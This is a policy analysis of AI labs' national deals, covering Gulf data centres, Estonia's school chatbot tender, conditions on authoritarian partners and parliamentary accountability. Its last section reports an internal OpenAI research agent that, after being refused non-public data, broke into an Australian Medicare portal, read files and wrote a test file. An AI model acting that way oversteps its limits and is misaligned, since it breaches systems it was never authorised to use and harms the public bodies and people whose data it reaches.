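Critics attack the act from opposite sides. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. Opponents from outside the EU mostly consider it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that a study by the think tank ECIPE puts the act's cost at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the Commission's highest estimate. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study, so the total deserves caution. The researchers attribute 69 per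 cent of the cost to redesigning and rewriting software. If they are even roughly right, European organisations are already so closely tied to foreign suppliers that leaving them would be very expensive.

Even a strict version of the act would protect access to computing better than access to frontier models, because its levels of assurance apply to cloud services. A European company could run a data centre that no foreign government can switch off, but an American lab whose model runs there would still have to obey an American order to withdraw it. The Commission has also moved away from the idea that Europe must build such models itself. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. Under that approach, European governments would keep buying their most capable models from labs that a foreign government can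 order to cut off access.

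## What host countries have received

How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on what it has received. In 2025 and early 2026 OpenAI announced data centres in countries from Norway to Argentina. The one in Abu Dhabi is close to opening, the Norwegian one is being built mainly for Microsoft, and the British project stopped before construction began. Agreements to supply AI to schools reached users sooner, but it is still unknown whether pupils learn more with it.

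### Six data-centre projects

The table gives the latest dated status of six projects linked to OpenAI. The figures for India, South Korea and Argentina come from the original announcements and reflect only plans.

| Project | Announced capacity | Under construction | In operation | Anchor customer | Share for local users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (May 2025) | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW in 2026 | 200 MW, almost finished (autumn 2026) | None confirmed | OpenAI | None announced |
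| Narvik, Norway (July 2025) | 230 MW, later 520 MW | 100 MW, due in 2027 (September 2026) | None confirmed | Microsoft, originally OpenAI | Priority access promised, no percentage |
| Stargate UK (September 2025) | 8,000 chips, later 31,000 | None at the only named site (April 2026) | None | OpenAI, until it paused the project | No figure |
| South Korea, with Samsung and SK (October 2025) | Two sites, starting at about 20 MW | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | OpenAI | No figure |
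| Argentina, with Sur Energy (October 2025) | Up to 500 MW | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | OpenAI, under a letter of intent | No figure |
| India, with Tata (February 2026) | 100 MW, later up to 1 GW | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | OpenAI | No figure |

The Abu Dhabi project has kept closest to its timetable. Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of the developer, Khazna, told Khaleej Times that by August 2026 the company had enclosed two buildings of 100 megawatts each and was installing equipment. Hundreds of pieces of equipment had reached the site before the regional war could delay them. Jasmin said he had never seen a project move so fast in about 30 years in the industry, though he has a commercial interest in the project. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* later described the first phase as almost finished, but in late October Zanon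 considered its progress unclear.

The war has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is now replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. This is compatible with Khazna's account if the first two buildings stay and only later ones move. Each site needs its own grid connection and guards, so the change will probably raise costs, but one attack would do less damage.

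### Norway and Britain

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with the cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. According to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, the site outside Narvik was supposed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI still listed the project among its European work in a policy paper for the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

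Three months later, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 chips there from 2027. This added to an earlier $6.2 billion deal for the site, and OpenAI had not closed a deal of its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get compute there through Microsoft. This is plausible, since OpenAI already gets compute through Microsoft in other countries. But Nscale's contract is with Microsoft, and OpenAI has no direct commitment to the site.

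Construction has continued without OpenAI as the direct tenant. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder Hent has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts and plans to finish them in 2027. The capacity is less than half of the 230 megawatts in the original plan, and the completion date is later than the partners had promised. Fenstad still calls OpenAI a customer of the site, which can be true if OpenAI rents from Microsoft.

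Microsoft won't necessarily step in wherever OpenAI withdraws. In November it declined an option to more than double the size of a contract with Nscale (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

Stargate UK was tentative from the start. OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them. The partners named one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, with about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity. When OpenAI paused the project in April, nobody had applied for planning permission or started building there, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. At the power per chip planned for Narvik, 31,000 chips would need about 71 megawatts, twice the park's current capacity.

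Bloomberg reported that Google would take over capacity that OpenAI had left open at an Nscale site in London. This helps Nscale but not the north-east.

Nscale's largest British project, which was meant for Microsoft and had no connection with Stargate UK, also ran into trouble. In October 2026 it faced years of delay because the grid couldn't supply enough power, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). Later that month Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had announced for the site, withdrew because of the power supply, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

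OpenAI had blamed regulation and energy costs for the British pause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" because other European countries have similar disputes over copyright, Computer Weekly reported. He thought energy costs might have played a part. But energy is much cheaper in Norway, and OpenAI didn't sign with Nscale there either.

A more general explanation, that OpenAI was cutting back everywhere, fits both countries. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bill McCluggage, a former British government IT director, saw as a reason to take fewer risks. The Decoder reported that it had also cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030. (The original figure is unrelated to the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge.) A host government can offer cheaper power or change a law,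 but it can do little about a supplier that has decided to spend less everywhere.

### What one gigawatt requires

At its full size of one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran at full load throughout (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours). The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Zanon, so the site would add about 5 per cent to national demand. The first 200 megawatts would add 1 per cent. Norway uses roughly 140 terawatt-hours a year, so 230 megawatts at Narvik would come to about 1.4 per cent. These percentages are upper limits, because a data centre rarely runs at full load all the time.

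Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt American site costs $35 billion including the chips, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. Stan's figure of $30 billion for the Emirati project is close to that if it refers to the one-gigawatt data centre. If it covered all five gigawatts, it would come to $6 billion per gigawatt, which is far too little to fill the buildings with advanced chips.

The Narvik plan allowed 2.3 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply about 435,000 chips. It would supply roughly 750,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which need about 1.3 kilowatts each. The newer chips each do much more computation, so a site with fewer of them can still have more computing power.

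Permanent jobs are much harder to estimate. The head of Hent's parent company said the Narvik project would bring jobs, skills and orders for local suppliers, but gave no figures. Most of the work at a data centre ends when construction is finished. Even if a one-gigawatt site employed 1,000 people permanently, the investment would be about $32 million per job. OpenAI's applied AI lab in Singapore is supposed to create some 200 jobs for about S$300 million, or S$1.5 million per job. A government that mainly wants skilled employment should therefore ask for a laboratory before a data centre.

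### Who may use the compute

None of the six projects has a published percentage of compute reserved for local users. In Abu Dhabi, the American operators can sell services to Emirati customers but have not announced any obligation to reserve capacity for them. At Narvik, the original partners promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access. Microsoft's later deal makes that promise harder to interpret, because OpenAI no longer rents the capacity directly.

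Even a small share of a project's computing capacity could make a large difference to its host. Five per cent of Stargate UAE's first phase would be 10 megawatts, about twice the power of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. A host could negotiate a share of this size without seriously weakening the project's finances, especially if local users paid for it. But the host must also be able to use the capacity, and India has struggled to find users for the chips it already subsidises.

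Location also brings some modest benefits, even without a reserved share. Data can stay in the country, answers may arrive slightly faster, and the electricity company gains a large customer.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia offers the best evidence on an access deal because several bodies have published figures on it. Its president announced the programme, AI Leap, in February 2025. The education ministry, companies and private donors fund it. In January 2026, pupils in the 10th and 11th grades began receiving ITI, a learning app that Estonian researchers developed with OpenAI. ITI looks like ChatGPT but asks questions that lead pupils towards an answer instead of giving it at once. The programme now covers all upper-secondary grades and vocational schools, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*.

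| Figure | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20,000 pupils and 4,600 teachers (May 2026) | OpenAI | People whom ChatGPT Edu "reaches" |
| About 12,500 pupils (first year) | AI Leap | ITI accounts opened |
| 4,000 to 5,700 pupils (spring 2026) | AI Leap | Monthly use of ITI |
| About 3,200 pupils (November 2026) | Delfi, an Estonian news site | Weekly use of ITI |
| 3.07 out of 5 | AI Leap | Satisfaction with ITI among 182 pupils |
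| 1.8 hours a week | AI Leap | Time saved, as estimated by 723 teachers |
| Not yet known | University of Tartu and Stanford University | Effect on learning |

OpenAI did not define "reaches", but it presumably means that the pupils had licences. The figures from Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, are much lower. In Visak's *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, monthly users in the spring were 32 to 46 per cent of the pupils who had opened an account. In November, only one in six pupils with licences were weekly users, but the foundation behind the programme considers this a solid result for a trial.

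Pupils told Delfi that they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster. Visak said in ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* that pupils in a survey called ITI "really annoying" but also saw potential in it. Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu, who leads the study of the programme's effects, argues that pupils learn more from an app that makes them think, though they may not like it. "Learning takes time," he said, according to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*. If he is right, use is low partly because the app is better designed for learning, but pupils who have stopped using it don't benefit from that design.

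The clearest change has been among teachers. In autumn 2024, 47 per cent said they had never used AI at work. By spring 2026, about 95 per cent of respondents to a survey of AI Leap's teacher programme had used it, most with ChatGPT and a third also with Google's Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The programme does not account for the whole increase, because the second survey covered its own participants and many teachers would have tried AI anyway as it spread.

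In November 2026, OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* presented the company's report on school partnerships. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, the report warns that activated accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that a supplier can't refuse. This is good advice, and OpenAI gave it even though some of the report's figures are unflattering to its own product.

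The Tartu and Stanford study should eventually provide better evidence. It covers more than 20,000 pupils, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. But OpenAI describes itself as a collaborator in the research, so the study isn't fully independent of the supplier. Its value will depend on who controls the data, who chooses the tests and whether the researchers can publish a disappointing result.

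The study also needs the right comparison, because pupils without ITI cannot be assumed to work without AI. Sutrop recalls in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that in early 2024, before the programme began, 90 per cent of Estonian upper-secondary pupils had used AI for their studies, mostly free commercial products. A convincing test would compare similar classes that use ITI, ordinary chatbots or neither, and then have all the pupils sit an exam without AI.

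Comparisons of users with non-users can mislead. In the OECD's PISA tests, pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average, Park reports. The OECD's Andreas Schleicher cautions that chatbots may not have caused the difference, since struggling pupils may be more likely to ask for help.

Guidance from teachers may matter more than the licence. A survey of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries by ThinkYoung, a think tank, found that 36 per cent let AI do their assignments when teachers gave no guidance, compared with 18 per cent when teachers did. The pupils reported their own behaviour, and schools that give guidance may differ in other ways. Still, the result supports AI Leap's decision to spend much of its effort on teachers.

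### Claims from other countries

Most figures from other national programmes come from OpenAI. It says more than a million pupils and 100,000 teachers in Jordan have "engaged" with Siraj, an AI assistant for education. That would be a very large programme, but "engaged" could mean anything from asking one question to using Siraj every day.

In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is an average of about 34 prompts each, or between one and two per working day. This suggests that many teachers tried the product seriously, although first-month users also include people who are only curious.

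In an early university survey in Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators reported higher productivity, with estimated savings of around five hours a week. Estonian teachers estimated that they saved 1.8 hours. The two groups do different work and may have answered different questions, so Slovakia hasn't necessarily gained more. A government can learn little from such estimates unless researchers also record how long the work takes.

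Greece has received something more concrete, a start-up accelerator it runs with OpenAI that chose 21 companies from 240 applicants. In May 2026, its government also set rules for AI in secondary schools. Park, drawing on OpenAI's report, says the rules require trained teachers to supervise the use of AI and schools to assess privacy risks beforehand, and forbid fully automated grading. Such rules give a government some control over the product, whichever company supplies it.

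### Estonia looks for a new supplier

Estonia's agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027, and the foundation has opened a tender for the next supplier. The contract is worth up to €2 million and runs from March 2027 to August 2028. It must cover at least 20,000 pupils and 10,000 teachers, with room to grow to 42,000 pupils and 19,000 teachers. At the maximum price, this is about €3.70 per user per month before tax with the minimum number of users, and €1.80 with the maximum. The price includes adapting the product to Estonian schools.

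The tender is the best available test of the claim that access deals lock countries in. The foundation wants to keep developing ITI whoever wins, has worked with Google as well as OpenAI, and forbids the supplier from training models on users' data. This suggests that it still has a choice of supplier. If OpenAI wins the contract again, that alone wouldn't prove dependence, because OpenAI may have made the best offer.

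The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu analysed the programme's risks for the foundation. AI Leap summarises twelve of them, including a price increase that would burden the state budget and a service failure that would disrupt teaching. The centre also warned that an app built entirely in Estonia might be worse and less secure than one that uses a foreign cloud. Both options therefore carry risks, but a short contract with a proper tender limits the risk of relying on a foreign provider at modest cost.

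### Capacity, dependence and publicity

The best evidence that these deals build capacity in host countries comes from Abu Dhabi and Estonia. Abu Dhabi's data centre is a physical asset that few countries have, and Estonian teachers have gained a skill they can use with other companies' products. But the Abu Dhabi data centre isn't confirmed to be running, and its operators have announced no share of the compute for Emirati users. Norway will probably gain a data centre too, but more as a host to Microsoft than as a partner of OpenAI.

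These projects do not yet show the deep dependence that critics predict, partly because the deals are so new. Estonia can change supplier after less than two years. Narvik found another tenant, but that tenant is also American, so the change did not reduce dependence on the United States. The critics' case is stronger on whether a project gets built at all, since OpenAI could leave north-east England without a data centre by changing its mind.

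The view that many memoranda are mainly publicity fits Britain and Norway quite well. OpenAI put the Stargate name on both projects before committing to rent anything, and politicians could announce investments that the parties had only proposed to explore. Chile's non-binding memorandum also shouldn't count as capacity until its work plan produces something. The publicity view does not fit Abu Dhabi, where two large buildings are standing, or Estonia, where thousands of pupils use the product every week, though many more do not.

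A few unpublished numbers would settle much of the argument. For data centres, the most useful are the megawatts in operation, the share that local customers use and the price they pay. If Emirati organisations used a fifth of the first phase on ordinary commercial terms, the capacity view would be much stronger. A share near zero would mean that the UAE mainly hosts computing for others. For access deals, governments would need to publish what they pay, what changing supplier costs and how well pupils do in tests without AI. Estonia could provide all three within about a year if the foundation publishes the winning bid and the researchers finish their study.

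## Whether conditions hold in authoritarian states

Emirati journalists, unlike Estonian ones, are not free to publish unflattering figures about their country's deal with OpenAI. The UAE was nevertheless the first partner in a programme that OpenAI created to spread "democratic AI", which it defined in May 2025 as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples included free competition, people's freedom to choose how they use AI, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

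The UAE bans political parties, and speech that causes "damage to national unity" is punishable by life imprisonment or death, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Freedom House, an American organisation, scores the country 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Defenders of the partnership therefore have to show either that conditions can restrain such a government or that the deal does more good than harm without them.

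### The case for engagement

OpenAI argued at the launch that its programme would help the United States counter China's influence, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported. The UAE's agreement with the United States partly supports this argument. The country agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who studies China's exports of surveillance technology, expects American involvement to reduce the UAE's use of Chinese products. But he said in Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* that the Chinese AI already in its public surveillance systems would stay for some time.

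Hosting American models locally may also draw customers away from Chinese ones. Computer Weekly found that governments in the Middle East and Asia had been running DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on their own machines because data rules kept them from using American services hosted abroad. OpenAI now lets eligible companies and public bodies in the UAE have their requests processed on chips inside the country, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Only the United States and Europe have the same option. However, some of the new customers may come from Meta's Llama, which was also popular in the region, and China would lose no users when they switch.

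Engagement could also give the lab influence over how a government uses AI. OpenAI can set limits on a model it hosts and withdraw it, whereas Alibaba cannot control how a government uses a downloaded copy of Qwen. This influence is the best human-rights argument for engagement, but the argument holds only if OpenAI can detect abuse and is willing to lose revenue to stop it.

Others defend the deal by pointing to living standards. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes the Emirati administration as exceptionally competent and finds that growing prosperity has given the ruling families wide legitimacy. The head of a political consultancy told Computer Weekly anonymously that the country aimed to make its citizens richer and give them a good life, not to become a democracy. This is a reason to sell AI to the UAE, but anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that the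 AI is democratic.

### The case against

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who controls G42, also chairs the investment fund MGX. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok. According to The Intercept, Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab later linked the app to G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon. An engineer who had worked at G42 told Wired that AI analysed all the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

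This evidence is about an earlier app, not a frontier model. But a language model can read and summarise far more messages than any team of officers, so it would make such monitoring cheaper. Jan Völkel, who follows the region for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, expects the government to use modern technology to control citizens and sees no particular reason to hope for political improvement.

Weak courts and a controlled press make abuse harder to discover. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for Israel's defence ministry, according to SendTech Times' *Microsoft Human Rights Review Puts Cloud and AI Contracts Under Pre-Contract Scrutiny*. Press investigations had prompted Microsoft to look into how the Israeli military was using its technology. A supplier sometimes enforces its conditions against a state, but it may first need journalists to reveal how the state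 is using its technology. An Emirati official would take a much greater risk than an Israeli one by speaking to a reporter.

The data centres are also in physical danger. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in an April 2026 video that included a map of the site's supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the strikes on its data centres. Emirati officials are considering air defences for the campus, and may put the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. If the network holds military data, the limits on how the state may use its AI matter more.

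Critics also fear that the deals hand strategic capacity to an unaccountable government. Computer Weekly estimates that the planned gigawatt is three times the computing power the whole country had when OpenAI announced the project. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees AI services as a possible export industry, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Such exports could make other countries dependent on the UAE. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, expects OpenAI's Frontier platform to cut some planning work from months to hours. As long as American companies operate Stargate UAE and control the models, they limit how much capacity the UAE gains for itself.

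### Conditions that protect the technology

OpenAI's written security conditions are strict. Under the security principles it published for the country programme, nobody may access its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access. It also assesses each new model before deployment and accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places. The principles mention cryptography and hardware protections but name no outside auditor.

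Control of a model's weights is harder to guarantee once the model runs abroad, because answering a request on a chip in the UAE requires loading the weights there. OpenAI can encrypt the weights and keep the keys, so stealing a disk would not be enough to obtain them, but people with physical access to the machines have more opportunities to attack them than people on another continent. Red Hot Cyber found no indication that the Emirati government will get access to the model's internal components or the right to modify how it works.

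The US government has strong reasons to enforce these conditions, since stolen weights or diverted chips could end up in China. It can use audits, export licences and G42's voluntary monitoring system. The monitoring might detect a Chinese company training a model in Abu Dhabi, but it could miss a police officer using a chatbot to summarise a dissident's messages.

### Conditions that protect people

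Limits on how the Emirati state may use the models depend mainly on OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. It also ruled out using them for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI also promised that localisation could affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

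On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were building a chatbot for the Emirati government. They planned to tune it to the local dialect and might restrict what it could discuss. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

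Such a chatbot might not break OpenAI's promise about facts, because the promise covers consumer products and this version is for officials. The general ban on manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a pro-government slant counts as manipulation. An official who drafts public information with a slanted model could pass the slant on to citizens who never use the model.

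Ordinary users in the UAE keep the global version of ChatGPT, subject to local law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, limits how far they can be localised, with an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI promises to tell users in each answer what type of information it has left out and why. This is more honest than silent censorship, which users may never notice. But Emirati speech laws are so broad that the exception could cover a great deal of political criticism. Being told that a question touches on forbidden material may also make some people afraid to ask another.

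OpenAI published a separate policy for national security and law enforcement in July 2026. It acknowledges that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Under the policy, strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not alone decide whether OpenAI works with them. OpenAI can narrow, suspend or end a partnership if the partner persistently violates OpenAI's principles. Checking permits for food imports probably falls outside this policy, although the police could one day want the same technology.

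OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands as countries that had recently gained access to the company's cyber-defence programme. It also names EU institutions and a growing partnership with Britain, but no Gulf state. OpenAI may therefore trust the UAE with office work but not with its most dangerous tools. However, the list covers only about a month, so the UAE may not have had an agreement yet.

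### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Microsoft had already tried to attach conditions to a large Emirati deal. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although no government is a party to it. Microsoft (2024) described the agreement as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

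Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cyber and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and customer identity checks. It had consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the draft in response. Microsoft's account does not include the detailed wording or the penalties for a breach. "Responsible AI" is the only item that might cover surveillance of citizens, and Microsoft did not say what that standard forbids.

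Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) reports that by September 2024 a joint compliance committee of Microsoft and G42 was meeting every quarter and staff were reviewing progress every week. G42 and its affiliates had stopped doing business with anyone on the US government's consolidated screening list, which names foreign companies and people under American trade restrictions. G42 was also moving its older public cloud systems to Microsoft's Azure, which gives Microsoft more technical control and makes G42 more dependent on it.

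Under President Biden, Microsoft received licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, nearly quadrupling the total to 81,900. Microsoft uses them to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The approvals suggest that American officials were satisfied with the safeguards, but they are weak evidence of compliance because the Trump administration also wanted to sell more American AI abroad.

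Abu Dhabi's government has since become a major customer. It signed a contract with Microsoft and G42's Core42 for a cloud system meant to handle 11 million government interactions a day, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42*. Such a system could improve public services and hold an enormous amount of information about residents.

Microsoft's stake in G42 and its board seat help it see what the company is doing, but the stake also gives it a financial reason to avoid a public dispute. Washington can enforce the rules on chips, but an Emirati who suspects the government of misusing the system is not a party to the agreement and has no independent court to turn to.

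### Gulf funds as shareholders

Gulf states are also buying shares in the labs. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, Albergotti reported. In this secondary sale, existing shareholders sold their own shares, so OpenAI raised no money. In November 2026, when OpenAI signed its latest agreements in Abu Dhabi, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round that would raise $20 billion to $30 billion for the company (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

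xAI has attracted Saudi interest. In 2025 Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a $10 billion venture fund that was reportedly in talks with both xAI and OpenAI, according to Sherwood News. Talks alone give a fund no rights in either company.

Anthropic's case attracted more criticism because the company had taken a firmer position. It had turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited in The American Bazaar. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human-rights abuses in authoritarian countries.

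In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that he accepted this would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success, and he saw "a very large benefit" in access to the capital. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a communications problem.

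Amodei argues that a safety-minded lab without enough money would fall behind less careful rivals, so refusing the investment would not make the world safer. This is a serious argument, but almost any lab could use it to justify almost any investor. Amodei also conceded the main objection when he wrote that the money would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. A fund that may join the next funding round can have influence without voting, because the company has a reason not to offend it.

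The Intercept reported that MGX joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. The May round valued the company at $965 billion, so MGX received only part of the less than 7 per cent that went to all the round's investors. A $1 billion investment at that price would buy about 0.1 per cent. The Intercept, which is strongly critical of Anthropic, also says MGX's stake and influence are probably limited. Neither The Intercept nor Albergotti reports that MGX received a board seat, special voting power or a right to confidential information.

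Critics still think the investment hurts Anthropic's credibility. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper that called for democracies to lead in AI but did not mention its Emirati shareholder, MGX. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's stand against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction. The omission doesn't show that MGX influenced the paper, which focused on competition with China.

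### Which claims outsiders can check

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE is moving away from Chinese AI | Public contracts and partnerships | Equipment inside the security services |
| American rules protect chips and weights | Licence approvals and company statements | Audit results and attempted thefts |
| ChatGPT tells users what local law has removed | Answers to the same questions in Abu Dhabi and abroad | The version for officials |
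| OpenAI's rules prevent surveillance | Published policies and any account closures that OpenAI announces | What officials ask the models to do |
| Gulf shareholders influence the labs | Investors' names and the labs' later public decisions | Shareholder agreements and private requests |

Technical evidence can narrow some of these gaps. The Intercept examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records can't show how many people use Claude or for what purpose, but Anthropic could investigate both with its own data, as far as its contracts allow.

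OpenAI's influence on Emirati politics is the hardest claim to test, because nobody can observe how the government would have behaved with Chinese models instead. If OpenAI turned down a specific Emirati request, lost business as a result and published the reason, outsiders would have better evidence that its conditions hold than any policy document provides. The government chatbot could provide such evidence if OpenAI let independent researchers ask it political questions and compare its answers with those of the global version.

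## Who answers for the deals

Democracies have more ways than the UAE to hold labs, and the ministers who deal with them, to account. Parliaments can question both, auditors can follow public money, courts can hear claims, and journalists can request documents. Australia tried several of these in late 2026, after it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The result was an apology, almost a hundred pages of documents and a government promise of new laws, but nobody had been penalised by the end of November.

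### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

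News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

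OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said his colleagues had written to technical staff because they saw the breach as a technical matter. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email. If so, direct access to a lab's chief executive did not get the government an early warning, though Altman may not have known about the breach.

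OpenAI had no published memorandum with Australia's federal government. The government's first arrangement with a lab under its National AI Plan was with Anthropic, and the second was with Microsoft, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. As part of what it calls "OpenAI for Australia", OpenAI signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, a private data-centre company, on a large campus in Sydney. The Australian government was not a party to it, although the partners advertised the campus as sovereign computing capacity for government and others. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the state of South Australia, whose premier, Peter Malinauskas, visited the company's San Francisco headquarters to sign it, Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*.

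The news might not have come any sooner under a federal memorandum. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic provides for exchanges about risks but contains no duty to report incidents and no deadline.

### What a parliamentary inquiry can compel

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Houses of the federal parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. The committee was therefore already in place when the public heard about Medicare five weeks later. It called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon.

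Australian committees usually receive the power to summon witnesses and demand documents. Anyone who refuses may be in contempt of parliament. A 1987 law sets the maximum penalty for contempt at six months in prison for a person and a fine of A$25,000 for a company. OpenAI was spending about A$717,000 a day on a review of its agents' past behaviour, so the maximum fine would equal about 50 minutes of that spending. Prison is a more serious threat, but only to people Australian authorities can reach.

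Altman was in the United States. O'Loan (2023) concludes that a committee of the New South Wales parliament probably can't summon a witness from outside the state, because the state's 1901 law doesn't clearly extend that far and requires someone to serve the summons in person. Federal committees have different legal powers, but American police would not arrest someone for contempt of the Australian parliament. The committee's compulsory powers were therefore useful mainly against OpenAI's staff and documents in Australia.

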